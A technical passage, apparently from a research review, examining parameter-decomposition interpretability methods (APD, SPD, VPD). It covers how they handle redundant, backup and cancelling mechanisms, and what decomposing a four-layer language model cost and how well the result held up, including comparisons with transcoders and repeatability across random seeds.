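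## Redundant, backup and cancelling mechanisms

Under the mechanism-first definition, a network's features depend on which mechanisms each input uses. The removal test identifies which mechanisms must stay in place to keep the output the same. These two sets of mechanisms can differ when a network has more than one way to produce an output, or when two of its mechanisms work against each other. The small examples below, which are illustrative calculations rather than published results, show where they differ.

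### When either mechanism is enough

Suppose two mechanisms contribute *a* and *b* to a sum, and a later nonlinear function caps the sum at 1:

$$\text{output}=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

On this input, *a* = *b* = 1. Removing either mechanism alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw seems to be a cause. Mueller warns that interpretability researchers who remove one part at a time will miss pairs of neurons that feed into something that saturates, like the capped sum here.

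APD misses them too. The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either contribution has no effect on the output. The gradients are therefore zero, which makes both attributions zero.

The strict removal test does better because it includes joint removals. Each mask can fall as low as the mechanism's importance, so the output stays at 1 only if

$$g_a+g_b\ge 1$$

The test shows that the pair must contribute something on this input, but the penalty on the importances determines how the two share that contribution. The penalty raises each importance to the power *p*, so the best split depends on *p*.

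| Importances | Penalty at *p* = 2 | Penalty at *p* = 1 | Penalty at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

VPD lowers *p* steadily from 2 to 0.4, so sharing has a lower penalty than choosing one mechanism for the first five-eighths of training and a higher penalty after that. Nothing in the example favours *a* over *b*, so the choice could depend on the random starting values.

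The SPD paper's argument that *p* = 2 is safe doesn't apply to redundant pairs. It assumes that if a subcomponent splits in two, the network needs both halves at full strength, but with a redundant pair it is enough to have each member at half strength.

Neither split describes the pair well. If we plot the two masks as a point in a square, the safe combinations fill a triangle covering half of it. Two separate importances can only mark out a rectangle, so no choice of importances can express that the network needs at least one of the two. Importances of 0.5 and 0.5 give a rectangle covering a quarter of the square, and importances of 1 and 0 give only a single edge.

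Random removals also enforce the requirement only weakly. If both importances are 0.3, the lowest permitted masks reduce the output to 0.6, but the squared error averages only 0.004 over random masks. VPD's search for harmful masks should easily find this fault.

The redundancy disappears if both mechanisms are rank-one pieces of the same matrix and share a read vector or a write vector, because they then add up to a single rank-one piece that contributes 2. An importance of 0.5 is enough for that piece, with a penalty of 0.76 at *p* = 0.4. The problem remains for mechanisms in different matrices and for pieces that share neither vector.

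### Dividing the inputs between two copies

VPD's frequency penalty penalizes each use of a subcomponent more when that subcomponent is used often, which favors a third answer, splitting the positions between the two mechanisms. Suppose 1,000 positions in a batch need one of the two mechanisms. If the predictor marks *a* as important at all of them, the frequency penalty is about 9,970 before scaling. If it marks *a* at 500 positions and *b* at the other 500, the penalty is about 8,970. The ordinary importance penalty is the same either way. With the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model, splitting the positions lowers the sum of the two penalties by about 8 percent.

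To do this, the predictor has to distinguish the two groups of positions and mark exactly one mechanism in each. SPD's predictors couldn't do so in this example, because each receives only its own subcomponent's activation, which is always the same. VPD's predictor receives activations from the whole network, so it could use almost any property that varies, such as whether the sentence contains a comma. An uneven division also lowers the frequency penalty, to about 9,500 for a split of 900 and 100.

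The mechanism-first definition would then assign mechanism *a* a feature like "in a sentence with a comma", even though the network runs both mechanisms in the same way on all of these inputs. The feature would describe how the predictor breaks ties between the two mechanisms.

It isn't clear how often large models contain such pairs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Networks contain a lot of redundancy, since researchers can often remove many of their weights with little loss of performance. But when several parts promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

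### A backup that acts only after a removal

Now suppose that one mechanism does all the work and a backup makes up for whatever is missing. With masks *m*<sub>a</sub> for the main mechanism and *m*<sub>b</sub> for the backup,

$$\text{output}=m_a+m_b(1-m_a)=1-(1-m_a)(1-m_b)$$

The backup contributes nothing in the intact network but supplies the whole output when the main mechanism is removed. Yet the formula on the right stays the same if we swap *a* and *b*, so no test based only on the output can identify which mechanism is the backup. The strict test requires an importance of 1 for one of them and lets the other fall to 0. Gradients don't help, because the backup offsets any small weakening of the main mechanism and both attributions are again zero.

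The frequency penalty can even favour the backup. Suppose the network also needs the main mechanism at 3,000 other positions in the batch, but needs the backup at no others. Marking the main mechanism as important at the 1,000 disputed positions adds about 13,200 to the penalty, while marking the backup there adds about 9,970. The decomposition would then give a feature to a mechanism that does nothing in the intact network.

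Language models can compensate for removed parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then added more to the score of the token the model had originally preferred. Late MLP layers normally lower that token's score, and many of them now lowered it less. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, can teach the network to cope with missing parts, but this model was trained without it.

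McGrath and colleagues also compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the token's score, and the total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is removed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt later layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

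Some of this repair happens without a backup mechanism. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part, possibly 30 percent, to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons, which vary from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally erase some of the head's output, and they erase less when the head is removed.

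Incomplete repair helps the removal test identify the main mechanism. If a backup can restore only 90 percent of the output, marking it as the important mechanism leaves an error whenever the main one is removed, whereas marking the main one leaves none. Even a small error should outweigh the backup's advantage, which in the example above is only about 0.0003 per use in VPD's loss. But training may not be precise enough to respond to such small differences, because the language-model decomposition still had an average KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that repair is nearly complete for some heads, and in those cases the test could easily identify the wrong mechanism.

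### Mechanisms that cancel

When two mechanisms push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, the output is

$$1+m_a-m_b$$

Removing both mechanisms leaves the output at 1, but removing only one changes it to 0 or 2, so both count as important under the strict test. APD would also detect them, because their gradients aren't zero.

Counting both makes the explanation longer, but it protects anyone who edits one of the mechanisms or joins explanations of different inputs.

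An experiment in the VPD paper suggests how much this can matter on real text. Given "The princess lost", the four-layer language model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this single prediction. When they tested the importances on random and deliberately harmful removals, 150 subcomponents remained. When they used the importances directly as masks, without either test, only six remained. These six formed two short pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other predicting a pronoun after the verb.

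Running only the six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, well above the original model's. But when an adversary could restore any of the other subcomponents, it drove the probability below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six fail to suppress pathways leading to other predictions. This resembles cancellation on a larger scale. The competing pathways can be removed together with whatever counteracts them, but removing only what counteracts them ruins the prediction. Nobody has checked how many of the other 144 subcomponents counteract competing pathways. The larger set wasn't fully robust either, as harmful masks still reduced the probability to 0.443.

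Cancellation also seems to be common in larger models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The pattern was absent early in training and then grew stronger.

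These corrections change with the previous layer's contribution. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in its direction instead, which resembles a backup. They caution that this backup-like effect may come from a separate process, since removing the contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs normally.

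The removal test treats an adaptive correction differently from a fixed one. Let *a* be a mechanism that writes a proposal and *b* one that erases whatever *a* has written:

$$1+m_a(1-m_b)$$

The correction's importance is 1 because the proposal may be present at full strength, and the correction must then be at full strength too. The proposal's importance is 0 because removing it changes nothing while the correction is in place. The decomposition would therefore omit the mechanism that made the proposal and list only the one that erases it.

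This would produce some odd features. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that, at the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million" as candidates, and the next might use the context to erase the wrong ones. They haven't tested this account. If it is right, the feature of the mechanism that erases "thousand" is hard to describe without mentioning the earlier layer's error. The mechanism that added "thousand" would have no feature on this input, unless something else used "thousand" before it was erased.

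### Importance and counterfactual dependence

An output depends causally on a component, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, if the output would have been different without it. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe causal importance as "related but not identical" to this notion. They give self-repair as the reason, since a network may still compute the right output after losing an important subcomponent.

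A test of counterfactual dependence removes one component and keeps everything else, whereas a test of importance removes it when any of the components marked as unimportant may also be missing.

| Case | Does removing one mechanism alone change the output? | Importances |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No | Add up to at least 1 |
| Main mechanism and backup | No | 1 for one of them, 0 for the other |
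| Fixed cancellation | Yes, for both | 1 for both |
| Adaptive correction | Only for the correction | 1 for the correction, 0 for the proposal |

The two notions agree for the cancelling mechanisms and disagree for the redundant ones. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent is part of a set that is enough to produce the output, and that this set would not be enough without it. Because a different set might be enough without the subcomponent, an importance of 1 doesn't always mean that removing it must affect the output, although the VPD paper says it should.

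Removing one part at a time would work less well, because it finds nothing in the redundant cases. Mueller also argues that such omissions are unlikely to be random. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so researchers would systematically overlook the more redundant kinds. VPD should find at least one member of each redundant set, which reduces this bias but still leaves out the other members.

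### Two overlapping detectors

The closest thing to a redundant pair in the published decompositions is 1.attn.k:218 and 1.attn.k:485, the two key subcomponents that interact with the copula-verb subcomponent 1.attn.q:308. Both respond to "it", so in a phrase like "it is" either can direct attention from the verb back to "it".

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the two interactions as mostly overlapping but somewhat specialised. The one involving 1.attn.k:485 contributes less attention to "it", and in "make it probable" only the other interaction detects "it". Attention then moves similar information in both cases. The same four value subcomponents are most likely to be important whichever key subcomponent is important, though a fifth tends to be important only with 1.attn.k:485.

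The softmax in an attention head can act like the cap in the first example. In the earlier two-token example, halving a score difference of 10 barely changed the weight on the first token. If two interactions each supplied half of that difference, either one alone would give the first token almost the same weight as both together.

VPD tends to mark both key subcomponents as important in such phrases. Either each adds something that the other can't replace, or training missed a shorter description. The obvious test would be to remove the two separately and then together, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report doing this. They did check for duplication among the attention heads in the same layer that attend to the previous token, and found that these heads mostly read different information, with very limited redundancy. The evidence from this small model points more towards partial specialisation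 than towards true duplicates.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to require the network to reproduce its internal activations as well as its output. In the first example, the sum before the cap is 2, so both mechanisms would get an importance of 1. In the backup case, the main mechanism would have to be kept because its contribution shows in the activations, but the backup could be removed. This solves both problems and fits the ordinary meaning of "use" better.

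However, the decomposition would then also have to reproduce interference, which Braun and colleagues wanted to avoid in APD. In an additional run of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained directly on internal activations under random masks. The squared error was 0.33, compared with 0.41 without this training. VPD therefore already preserves most of what this training would. But these figures average over all activations, so they could easily hide occasional swaps between a mechanism and its backup.

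Another repair keeps the test but reports every minimal set, meaning every set of mechanisms that passes the test but would fail it if any member were left out. For the redundant pair, the minimal sets are *a* alone and *b* alone. The number of sets grows quickly, since ten independent pairs give 1,024. Reporting each pair as a local rule, such as "at least one of these two", would be more practical because ten pairs need only ten rules.

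Finding the pairs is harder, because the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use form about 50 million pairs. Mueller suggests removing the parts already found and looking for others that become important, which should reveal backups. For VPD, one could force an important subcomponent's mask to 0, learn new importances as in the "princess" experiment, and see which other subcomponents' importances rise. An average position in the text has about 205 important subcomponents, so testing each one would take about 205 runs.

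Mueller also recommends both removing parts and adding them back. When both members of a redundant pair have been removed, restoring either one restores the output, so this test identifies both. The test doesn't distinguish a main mechanism from its backup, since each can restore the output alone. To tell them apart, we have to measure what each contributes in the intact network, for example by its direct effect.

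All of these repairs need to be tested on a case with a known answer. Mueller proposes building toy models with deliberate redundancy and backups, which none of the toy models used to test APD and SPD was designed to have. A useful toy model for VPD would place two copies of a mechanism in different layers and include an irrelevant property that varies between inputs. If the importances of the copies varied with the irrelevant property, the frequency penalty would be creating features that the network doesn't have.

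## Scaling from toy models to a language model

Searching for backups could add hundreds of runs per token position to methods that already need a lot of compute. Compute requirements limited APD to toy models and SPD mostly to slightly larger ones, but VPD has decomposed a language model with 28 million weights in its layers. Results for language models are also harder to check, because nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model.

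### Storing and testing the components

For a *d* × *d* matrix, which has *N* = *d*² weights, an APD component stores *N* numbers and an SPD subcomponent stores 2*d*. The total depends on how many components or subcomponents the matrix needs.

| Number of components | APD stores | SPD stores |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | *N*<sup>1.5</sup> | 2*N* |
| *N* | *N*² | 2*N*<sup>1.5</sup> |

The bottom row is the worst case Braun and colleagues had in mind, where memory grows with the square of the number of weights. VPD's settings for the language model are closer to the top row, with 512 or 1,024 subcomponents for each attention matrix of 768 rows and columns. But we can't tell from a single model how the number of mechanisms grows with model size, so nobody knows which row better describes larger models.

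APD would also have been extremely slow on a language model, because its attributions take one backward pass per output, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens has that many outputs at every position. SPD needs one masked run of the whole network and one for each matrix, regardless of the number of outputs. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the SPD paper's networks as only slightly larger and more complex than those APD could handle.

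### The first transformers

Each importance predictor in SPD receives only its own subcomponent's activation at a single token. In a transformer, this is often not enough. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the example of a text that mentions a river bank and then a bank manager. Both occurrences of "bank" can produce the same activation, although the second is likely to matter more for what follows "manager". The paper therefore adds a small attention layer that lets the predictors use information from other tokens.

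It first tested the method on a toy task with sequences of 64 tokens. A special marker appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed the first marker. The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. In the first layer, the token after the first marker picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies its identity. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head.

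SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. In five of the six query, key and value matrices, it used only one, which was active at the expected tokens. For the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, SPD used 11 subcomponents, about five of them on each sequence. Each of the 11 is therefore needed for nearly half of the vocabulary on average, so their mechanism-first features must be large groups of tokens rather than individual tokens.

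The decomposed network's output and second-layer attention pattern were almost exactly right. The attention pattern's KL divergence was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first, probably because the training counted only the prediction at the final token, which most of the first layer's attention does not affect.

The study then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. It found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on 100 other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

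A decomposition that has to reproduce only two sentences can easily do so by building a new, smaller circuit in parts of the network that the sentences don't use, instead of finding the circuit the network uses. To discourage this, the study replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so a new circuit couldn't depend on all of its parts being present.

A second problem remains. Two short prompts occupy only a small part of activation space, so the subcomponents' directions outside that part are arbitrary. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* decomposed a 12-layer model on only two short prompts and found that removing any of the subcomponents badly disrupted predictions on general text. The 100 facts in the GPT-2 study were a much easier test.

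### A complete four-layer model

VPD's target model has a 768-dimensional residual stream and four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. About 39 million of its 67 million parameters are in the matrix that converts tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. VPD decomposed only the 24 matrices in the layers, which hold the other 28 million.

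Each layer started with 9,728 subcomponents. The table counts a subcomponent as in use if its average importance exceeded one in a million.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Important at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The 205 important subcomponents average fewer than nine per matrix, although each matrix has a rank of up to 768. Even if all 205 were in the MLPs, where the vectors are longest, their read and write vectors would contain about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the number of weights in the layers. If these subcomponents are enough to explain a prediction, nearly all of the network can be left out of the explanation.

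### How well the parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents are enough by running the model with different sets of them, always leaving out the remainders. They measured prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, on held-out text.

| What remains in the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
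|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All subcomponents, randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| All, each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the correct token's probability falls by about 21 percent on a geometric average. Much of a language model's training goes into improvements of this size. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which its loss was the same as the altered model's. A model reduced to its important subcomponents predicts text about as well as the original did after 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps.

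The measure heavily penalizes small errors near the end of training, when the loss falls slowly. An increase of 0.01 in the loss lowers the result by 18 percentage points. The measure is generous in another respect, because Bushnaq and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over the full 100,000 steps. A training run planned to stop after 11,800 steps would have lowered the rate sooner and probably reached a better loss by then.

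Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. When the autoencoder's output replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4, the model performed about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. VPD's figures compare well with this, since VPD replaces every layer. But the two models differ enormously in size and training, and the comparison assumes that both training runs used their compute about equally well, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out.

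The researchers could easily have improved the lower rows of the table by training on those masks directly. They didn't, because such training would reward decompositions that give the right output only when every idle subcomponent is removed. The low percentages are therefore partly the result of a stricter test. They still matter to anyone who wants to use a short list of subcomponents as an explanation, because the list doesn't account for much of what the model learned late in training.

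### What the decomposition cost

The subcomponents' read and write vectors contain about 121 million numbers, roughly four times the number of weights they decompose. The predictor of their importances is much larger. It takes in the 27,648 activations that enter the 24 matrices at each position, processes them in eight transformer layers with a width of 2,048, and outputs 38,912 importances. Leaving out a few small terms, its size is

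$$27{,}648\times2{,}048+8\,(4\times2{,}048^2+2\times2{,}048\times8{,}192)+2{,}048\times38{,}912\approx539\text{ million}$$

The predictor has about 540 million weights: 57 million in its input layer, 403 million in its transformer layers and 80 million in its output layer. This makes it 19 times as large as the part of the model it helps to explain. VPD also stores about 1.3 billion values for its search for harmful masks. The subcomponents, which made APD impractical, now take up less memory than either the predictor or these stored values.

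VPD trained for 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion tokens. The language model had trained on 52.4 billion. By the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, training the predictor alone took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, twice as many as training the language model. The masked runs of the language model required additional operations.

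Researchers still need some of this computation after training, because they have to run the predictor to find out which of the fixed subcomponents matter on a new text.

### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to VPD for the MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the model's loss rose for a given number of active parts.

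The result could depend on what counts as one part, so they counted in three ways:

- The simplest count is the number of active subcomponents per matrix, or of active latents per transcoder.
- A second count takes all the parts that contribute to one MLP's output. VPD needs subcomponents from two matrices for this, and a cross-layer latent may contribute to several MLPs.
- The third count is the total number of parameters in the active parts. An MLP subcomponent has 3,840, while a per-layer latent has 1,536. A cross-layer latent in the first layer also has 3,840, because it has a write vector for each of the four layers.

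VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did by all three counts. However, VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measures, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's activations. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens, about 4% of VPD's total.

Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with the first problem by training new transcoders on the final output. When transcoders replace several layers, a transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean inputs) or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders (passed-on errors). They trained per-layer transcoders on each kind of input and tested each version on both.

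| Method | Loss increase with clean inputs | Loss increase with passed-on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on passed-on errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD loses its lead when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for. With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained on clean inputs had an increase of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. They fail badly under the other condition. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP. Results from transcoders trained one layer at a time support this explanation. Their increase was only 0.13 to 0.19 when a single layer was replaced, but 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were.

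VPD's stability helps anyone who wants to know what an individual layer does. But it isn't entirely independent evidence of faithfulness, because VPD trains on random selections of masked matrices, which include situations much like both test conditions. For a researcher who only needs an accurate sparse replacement for the MLPs, a transcoder trained for that purpose works better and takes far less compute.

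### Attention spread over several heads

VPD has a clearer advantage in the attention layers, where activation-based methods have had difficulty with computations that involve several heads. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, so one query subcomponent can influence every head. In the four-layer model, each query subcomponent has a read vector, which sets the direction in the residual stream it responds to, and a write vector with 768 entries, 128 for each of the six heads.

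Bushnaq and colleagues used parameter decomposition to study attention to the previous token, a behaviour found in many language models. In layer 1, head 1 does this most, with about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads do it to a lesser degree. A head-by-head analysis would describe head 1 as the previous-token head and treat the others separately.

The decomposition attributes the behaviour to one query subcomponent, 1.attn.q:316, and one key subcomponent, 1.attn.k:329. Both are important at nearly every position. The weights alone show how much the pair changes an attention score at each distance between tokens. In several heads, the effect is strong for neighbouring tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.

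Removal experiments confirmed the interpretation. Removing 1.attn.q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

The same query subcomponent also interacts with 1.attn.k:119 to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. 1.attn.k:119 is important on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words. The interaction is strongest at longer distances, and the heads differ in how far back they attend. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues haven't traced how later layers use it.

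VPD might have found subcomponents that span heads whatever the network had learned, because nothing in its loss discourages them. Almost all the query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head. Suppose that each of the six heads had its own previous-token mechanism, and that all six read along the same vector. They would add up to a single rank-one matrix, like the circuits with a shared read vector in the ping-pong example. If the network used all six at every position, VPD would be expected to merge them, and merging would also reduce the description length. The finding would then be that the heads use a common read direction for this behaviour, which an analysis of separate heads could easily miss. VPD doesn't spread every subcomponent evenly across heads, however. The copula-verb subcomponent, 1.attn.q:308, has most of its weight in head 3, some in head 5 and very little elsewhere.

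The method for grouping subcomponents into larger components can also miss attention subcomponents that work together. It groups subcomponents that are important at the same position, but a query subcomponent acts at the current token and the matching key subcomponent acts at an earlier one. In an induction head, the two might never be important at the same position. Researchers then have to find these pairs another way, as Bushnaq and colleagues did by calculating interactions from the weights.

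### Larger models since May 2026

*Targeted Recovery* (July 2026), which Sharkey co-wrote, still describes the four-layer model as the largest with a full decomposition. It calls scaling to large models "costly and risky" and proposes decomposing only what a chosen set of texts requires. On those texts, a few rank-one subcomponents must reproduce the model's output. On all other text, each matrix also keeps a catch-all component of unlimited rank, so the method doesn't have to explain mechanisms that the chosen texts never use. Including the other text addresses the problem of arbitrary directions, because the subcomponents must not interfere there.

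In the four-layer model, decomposing everything needed for CSS, the web-styling language, took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights in its layers, the method found 248 subcomponents for the two prompts about importing numpy and pandas. Swapping write vectors in this model exchanged the two completions.

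Cao and colleagues worked at a much larger scale in September 2026, but with looser requirements. Besides single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, they decomposed all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. These components don't have to sum to the weights or withstand removals, so they needn't be parts of the original network. Some seem to correspond to mechanisms in the network, though. In a well-studied task, GPT-2 has to work out which of two people John gave a drink to, and one attention head helps to rule out the repeated name. When Cao and colleagues subtracted one query component and one key component from that head's actual weights, the relevant attention largely disappeared.

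Cao and colleagues also ran the only test of VPD itself on models with billions of parameters, and VPD did poorly. Its intruder-detection scores were close to chance, as described earlier, and its components were no better for editing. To test editing, they chose features from separately trained autoencoders, removed the components that seemed to affect those features most, and measured how well the change was confined to them. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the selected components from their own method confined the change 6.7 times as well as removing random ones when they targeted one feature, and 11.1 times as well when they targeted several. For VPD, the figures were 0.9 and 0.8, slightly worse than removing its components at random.

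The VPD runs trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13.1 billion in the original run, and used a narrower predictor. They also used the same importance penalty weight for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues list it among the settings that usually need tuning. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the penalty automatically to reach a chosen number of active components, but VPD still scored near chance on the two larger models. Poor tuning may explain part of the result, but nobody has yet shown that better tuning would fix it.

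### Whether VPD is ready for larger models

VPD's developers wrote in their announcement that they considered the approach more or less ready for models people care about. Goodfire is more cautious in its summary of the paper, where it expects larger models to require further work on the technique.

There are good reasons for some optimism about larger models. VPD extended decomposition from toy models to a real language model while keeping most of SPD's design, and it handles attention and MLP layers in the same way. It didn't use more subcomponents when given more. In the small model, most of the compute goes to the predictor and the search for harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues describe both as relatively simple and suggest that better versions may help with larger models.

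The predictor is also the most obvious obstacle. If it stayed 19 times as large as the weights being decomposed, a model with eight billion weights in its layers would need a predictor with about 150 billion. A proportionally smaller predictor might be enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they have investigated the predictor's depth less than some other settings, and they expect larger models to need larger predictors.

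Tuning is likely to get harder too, because each attempt involves a full training run and deeper models may need more steps in the search for harmful masks. The existing decomposition already fails when that search runs long enough, and its important subcomponents recover only about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories and found its components cleaner than those of the four-layer model. The two models differ in training text as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no reason to expect larger models to be easier to decompose.

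VPD is therefore ready for larger experiments, but there is little basis yet for trusting its results on a commercial model. A sensible next step would be to fully decompose the 12-layer model, which has three times as many weights in its layers as the four-layer one. *Targeted Recovery* has already identified subcomponents in that model whose removal or rewiring has predictable effects, so researchers could check the new decomposition against them.

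## Whether there is one right decomposition

If parameter components are a network's basic units, decomposing the network twice should produce the same components. When the result depends on random starting values or on a setting, part of the structure comes from the method rather than the network.

### Repeating the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on the four-layer language model five times, changing only the random seed. For each subcomponent in one run, they found its closest counterpart in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, some trained on the model's final output and others, as is usual, on each layer's activations.

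| Compared between seeds | Average best similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents, as whole matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD components, after grouping | 0.32 | not reported |
| Per-layer transcoders, final output | 0.44 | not reported |
| Cross-layer transcoders, final output | 0.35 | not reported |
| Per-layer transcoders, activations | 0.81 | not reported |
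| Cross-layer transcoders, activations | 0.61 | not reported |

The third row is the strictest test of the subcomponents, because two rank-one matrices are similar only if both their read and their write vectors match. The average of 0.28 is far above chance, but it could mean either that about a quarter of the subcomponents reappear almost exactly and the rest don't, or that all of them reappear in a distorted form. The first would be much more useful, since researchers could keep the subcomponents that recur and distrust the others.

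Training on the final output seems to account for much of the inconsistency, since it also makes transcoders far less consistent. Many different internal solutions can produce the same final output, but fewer can reproduce a layer's activations.

A decomposition method can be consistent without being correct. The singular value decomposition, for example, gives the same answer every time (unless singular values tie) but can't separate mechanisms in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give the result. They think there may be a space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms, just as networks have many equally good configurations of weights.

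The runs may disagree only because they split the same larger mechanisms differently. Suppose a mechanism leaves every vector in a plane unchanged. One run might split it into pieces along the two axes, and another into pieces along the two diagonals. The best-matching pieces have a similarity of only 0.5, but each pair sums to the same rank-two component, so the sums have a similarity of 1. Grouping the pieces should therefore remove this kind of disagreement, but in the experiment it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the runs found different mechanisms, or the grouping is unreliable.

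### Grouping the pieces

VPD's grouping algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group. A group is active at a position in the text if any member has an importance above 0.01. The algorithm calculates how much each possible merger would change the description length, then picks one at random, strongly favouring those that shorten it most. The top five candidates have a combined 63 percent chance of being picked. The randomness helps the algorithm recover from a bad early merger. It keeps merging until one group remains, and Bushnaq and colleagues use the grouping from the point where mergers stopped shortening the description.

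The groups depend on *α*, which sets how much rank adds to the description length. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully because they rarely needed the groups. They therefore describe the language model mostly in terms of rank-one pieces, which may or may not be whole mechanisms. The algorithm is also likely to miss groups of subcomponents that work together at different positions, such as the key and query subcomponents that detect "it is".

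Subcomponents can also be grouped by criteria other than joint use. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared joint use with measures based on Fisher information, which describes how small changes to the weights alter a model's predictions. The simplest of these measures, which Mayner had expected to do best, groups two subcomponents if changing them affects the predictions in similar ways.

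The comparison used 20 published SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. A score of 1 meant the groups matched the mechanisms perfectly, and 0 meant they did no better than chance. Grouping by joint use scored 0.99 and the Fisher measure scored −0.01. A more detailed gradient-based measure, K-FAC, scored 0.25 overall. Rounding the importances to 0 or 1 before comparing them made little difference with a cutoff of 0.1, but lowered the score to 0.76 with a cutoff of 0.01, the default in VPD's own grouping.

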